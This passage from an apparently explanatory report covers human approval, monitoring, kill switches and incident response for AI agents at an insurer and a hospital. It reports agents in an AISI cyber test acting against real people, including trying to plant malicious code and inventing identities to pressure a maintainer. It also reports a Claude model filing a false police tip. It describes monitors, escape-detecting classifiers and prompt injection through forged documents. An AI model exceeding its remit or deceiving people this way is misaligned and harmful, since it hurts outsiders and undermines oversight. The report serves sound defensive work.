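Suppose each request costs the insurer £5 in staff time, and C and L are still £40 and £5,000. With the best screen in the study, m was about 24% and r about 14%. With the short description, m was 55% and r about 8%. The table shows the cheapest response for each range of p.

| Screen | Allow | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranged around the consequence | Below 0.28% | 0.28% to 2.4% | Above 2.4% |
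| Short description | Below 0.37% | 0.37% to 1.1% | Above 1.1% |

A better screen widens the range in which asking a person makes sense. Above that range, the approver's mistakes cost more than the false blocks the approver would prevent. If 5% of invoices with an unregistered account were forged, the insurer should block payments to those accounts rather than let a clerk approve them. The clerk could still verify the new account by telephone and update the registry, which is different from judging a payment by its appearance.

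These figures are only illustrative, because the volunteers were not claims clerks and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. A clerk who sees one forgery in several hundred invoices may miss a larger share of the forgeries.

### How approval becomes a habit

People often approve actions that go beyond the assigned task, even when a system correctly flags them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The first group approved or refused each action individually. For the second, a model allowed the actions it judged safe and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for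 each.

| | Asked every time | Model chose what to refer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-task actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The model referred all seven out-of-task actions to people, who approved nearly half of them. Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140, which postponed the decision. They then approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions that came back to them. Participants who had to judge every action spent about eight seconds on each.

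Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. A claims clerk has less freedom, because a clerk's approval does not make it lawful to email a medical record. The comparison between groups is also imperfect, since Yan added some participants only to the group with rules, and that group saw only the requests that its own rules had referred to it.

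The group with fewer requests approved more of them, so Yan's results do not show that a high volume causes careless approval. Better evidence for that comes from people who stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. None of these studies followed the same reviewers as their workload grew, so they cannot show at what volume reviewers start approving out of habit.

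Michael and Roesner (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026) found that commercial agents rely heavily on user approval, and that the only alternative is often a model that approves actions on its own and gives the user little control. A regulated firm can do better by using fixed rules to settle the clear cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes applying prohibitions first, then allowing low-risk actions automatically, and sending only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

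If the insurer's clerks reviewed 2,000 payments a day at 33 seconds each, the work would take over 18 hours. Reviewing only 40 payments that no rule could settle would take 22 minutes. The insurer could also add a few test forgeries to the queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the clerks approve to estimate m for its own staff.

### Two incidents in which monitoring came too late

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of 122 runs and involved 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

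AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their test environment. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes this as a failure of authority, meaning that the agents could do more than anyone intended. The insurer's agent is in the same position if it can email anybody but should email only the people involved in a claim.

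AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitor on the test itself that could have blocked an action. The malicious code failed because a human maintainer on the intended victim's side refused to accept it.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work.

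The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 9 October Anthropic reported several unintended actions by its models during tests and internal use. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic admitted that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

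Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later. The police system had treated the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The log had contained everything needed to discover the problem since July, but like Knight Capital's unread emails, it was no protection until someone read it.

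Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further change, from monitoring to blocking. A classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

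### How far the incidents apply to a bank or hospital

The 10 runs out of 122 in the AISI test do not show how often a claims agent would misbehave, because the test differed from ordinary use. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber behaviour, the task was to break into a simulated network, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible unless the agent exceeded its remit. After a separate group of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic judged similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack.

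The false tip is closer to the insurer's situation, because the agent was doing ordinary web browsing when it filled in a form that its instructions had not mentioned. A claims agent might similarly answer a request that its designers had not foreseen. A regulated firm can avoid some of this by giving its agent a short list of tools instead of the open web. But strangers send the firm's agent documents in the hope of misdirecting it, a danger that neither test included. The agent also handles real money and real patients, so any harmful action that goes undetected hurts someone.

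The delays are the finding most likely to apply elsewhere. They depended on how two well-resourced organisations had arranged their monitoring, and an insurer with fewer specialists has no reason to expect quicker results from a log that nobody is assigned to read.

### Detecting, stopping and recovering

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents of this kind. They were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which is responsible for protecting American infrastructure from cyberattacks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls super intelligence agents, but it may also apply to firms that deploy them.

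The guidance recommends preparing for incidents by writing down the intended response to each defined scenario, building the means to enforce those responses automatically, and making sure staff can quickly block, contain or terminate an agent. It also recommends drills and a channel for outsiders to report problems. The table lists the practices for the later stages and how they might apply to the insurer.

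| Stage | Practices | For the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors | Stage a forged invoice regularly and confirm that the alarm reaches somebody; keep the monitor's settings out of the agent's reach |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; mitigate and shut down the activity | Withdraw the agent's tokens, hold its queued payments and emails, and copy its trace and memory |
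| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Correct the rule that failed, replay the incident against it, and restart with read-only access |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; inform the public | Tell the patient, the hospital and the regulator what the agent disclosed or paid |

If the agent is still sending records outside the company, the insurer should disable the mail tool before collecting evidence. But it should copy the agent's memory before restarting the agent, because a restart may erase the forged note that caused the leak.

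The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. An action that follows from a prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. A payment caused by an injected instruction would therefore be a security incident but not primarily a control incident. The insurer should use one response plan for both, since it probably won't know when an alarm is raised whether anyone misled the agent. The guidance also covers near-misses, so a refused attempt to email a medical record would be worth investigating even though the record wasn't sent.

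### The hazard of stopping halfway

Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. Suppose a hospital agent is replacing one blood-thinning drug with another, and an alarm stops it after it cancels the old prescription but before it orders the new one. The patient now gets neither drug. At the insurer, an agent that stops between making a payment and recording it may leave a claim that looks unpaid, so another agent or a clerk pays it again.

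Several practitioners therefore recommend more than one kind of stop. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval and a control that breaks repetitive loops, and recommends combining such controls with quarantine and rollback. Anthony (2026) reports in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* that the software company ServiceNow wants the response to depend on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process the agent supports. ServiceNow has products to sell, but the prescription example supports its point.

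A firm can design tasks so that stopping them is safer. The hospital could have its prescribing system make both changes in one step, so that either the patient switches drugs or nothing changes. Where that is impossible, the firm can mark safe points in each task, such as just after a payment is recorded in the ledger. A pause would then take effect at the next safe point, while a hard stop would take effect at once. A hard stop is right when the next action could be harmful, such as sending an email to an unknown address.

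A separate program or a member of staff also has to finish or undo the interrupted work, and can use the trace to find which steps took effect. The agent that set off the alarm should not do this, since it may still hold the false information that misled it. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises firms to work out before an incident what they can isolate without breaking production, and how much damage doing nothing would cause.

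### Observing before enforcing

A new rule may block far more legitimate work than its designers expected. The insurer can check for this by first running the rule in observe-only mode, in which the decision point evaluates every payment and records the result, but the enforcement point lets the payment through.

Suppose the insurer does this for four weeks and 6,000 payments. The rule would have refused 90 of them. Staff investigate and find that 84 were legitimate and six were forged. The false-block rate is about 1.4%. At £40 per false block and £5,000 per forged payment, enforcing the rule would have cost £3,360 and prevented £30,000 in losses, so the insurer should enforce it. It might first fix whatever caused most of the false blocks, such as a hospital group that uses one account for all its sites.

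The trial was expensive, however, because the six forged payments went out. The insurer could have learned much of this by running the rule on last year's invoices, for which it already knew the outcomes. Only recording also doesn't show what happens after a refusal. An agent whose payment is refused may split it or try another tool, and a fraudster may change the next invoice. To measure this, the insurer has to enforce the rule on a small share of claims.

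Observe-only mode is unsuitable when nobody can reverse the action. If the insurer let the agent email medical records for four weeks to see how often a rule would have flagged them, patients could be harmed by emails that should have been stopped. The insurer should hold every outside email that contains patient data until a clerk decides whether to send it. The clerks' decisions, with a second person checking a sample, would show how often the rule wrongly flags an email, and no such email would be sent unread. At 200 of these emails a day and 33 seconds each, the reviews would take just under two hours a day.
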